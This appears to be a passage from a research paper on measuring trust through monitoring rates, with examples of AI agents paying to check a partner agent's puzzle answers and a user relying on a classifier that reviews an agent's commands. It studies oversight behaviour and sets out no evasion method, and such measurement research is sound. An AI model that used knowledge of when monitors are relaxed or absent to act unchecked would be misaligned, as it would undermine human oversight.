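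When checks were free, every investor in the experiment by Goeschl and Jarke checked every time, whatever she thought of her partner. If a check cost more than an error could cost, presumably nobody would buy one. Checking rates can reveal differences in trust only at prices between these extremes, so an experimenter should try several.

Comparing how often an operator checks two partners during the same period rules out many other explanations for a low rate, because she is equally tired and busy with both. If she checks heater A three times an hour and heater B nine times, her workload can't explain the difference, though differences in how easy the heaters are to reach or in the consequences of failure could. Distrust can also spread from one partner to others. Opus and Sonnet responded to D's first failure by checking agents that had done nothing wrong. When this happens, the gap between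 two partners understates the effect of the failure.

A user who lets a classifier review an agent's commands may not trust the agent at all. She may be relying on the classifier to catch its mistakes. A researcher who counts the classifier's checks along with her own would see that the agent is closely monitored. The researcher could also tell her that the classifier will be off for an hour. If she then starts reading the commands, she trusted the classifier more than the agent.

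High monitoring rates can also have causes other than distrust. When a company requires an operator to read the thermometer every five minutes, or software requires approval for every action, the number of checks reflects the rule. Researchers can instead count only the checks beyond the required minimum, or lift the rule for a random sample of shifts and see which checks remain. They can also plant faults to see whether operators make the required checks carefully. Checks don't show distrust when they are free, either. Investors who checked every time at no cost were as willing to invest as those who checked less than half the time.

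### Chen's four criteria and the agent's mind

Chen proposes four conditions that a behavioural measure of trust should meet, and they cover much of the same ground:

- It should be history-dependent, so that the same agent checks a partner with a good record less than one with no record.
- It should be partner-specific, so that an agent can direct its checks at the partner that failed.
- It should be costly, so that a check uses up something of value and leaving it out carries a risk.
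- It should be separable from competence, so that an agent can't check less merely because it already knows the answer or has become better at the task.

The game meets the last two conditions by design, since each check costs a coin and the puzzles change every time. Whether the first two are met depends on what the models do. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro meet both fairly clearly. Opus meets the first, but it singled D out only after repeated failures. The evidence that Sonnet's number of checks depends on D's history is weak.

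An agent could meet all four criteria in one setting and still have a low monitoring rate in the next for reasons other than trust, such as being unable to act on what it learns or having handed its checks to another agent. Competence is also hard to hold constant outside a game. An experienced dairy operator may be able to tell from the heater's sound that it is working, and check the thermometer less often because listening is easier.

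Perret and colleagues recommend reduced monitoring as a measure that doesn't refer to an agent's internal state. The controls seem to weaken this advantage, because they are meant to show why an agent checks less. Chen argues that an agent can come to check D less only by inferring that D is reliable, and supports this by quoting an Opus agent's reasoning about "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". Chen makes no claim about internal beliefs, but an inference is an internal process, and an agent's account of its reasons is a kind of reported trust.

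The controls require neither. They show how an agent's checking depends on its partner's record when the price of checking, the stakes and the agent's abilities stay the same, so they describe behaviour across several situations rather than one. The truster in Han and colleagues' model would pass these controls, since it checks each partner less after a few good rounds and more after a bad one. It consists of a few simple rules, which we can describe completely without deciding whether it believes anything.

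It is harder to measure monitoring in people without making assumptions about their psychology. An experimenter who pays a bonus assumes that participants care about the money, and if they don't check more often, she has to guess whether they trust the partner or find the bonus too small. Castelfranchi and Falcone also define monitoring as having a purpose, so a user who accepts a request without reading it has not monitored anything, even though the log shows the same click as it would for a careful reader. Planted faults provide indirect evidence, because someone who catches them has usually taken in what she saw. The problem is smaller for an AI agent that pays a coin and solves its partner's puzzle again, because the log contains its answer as well as the payment.
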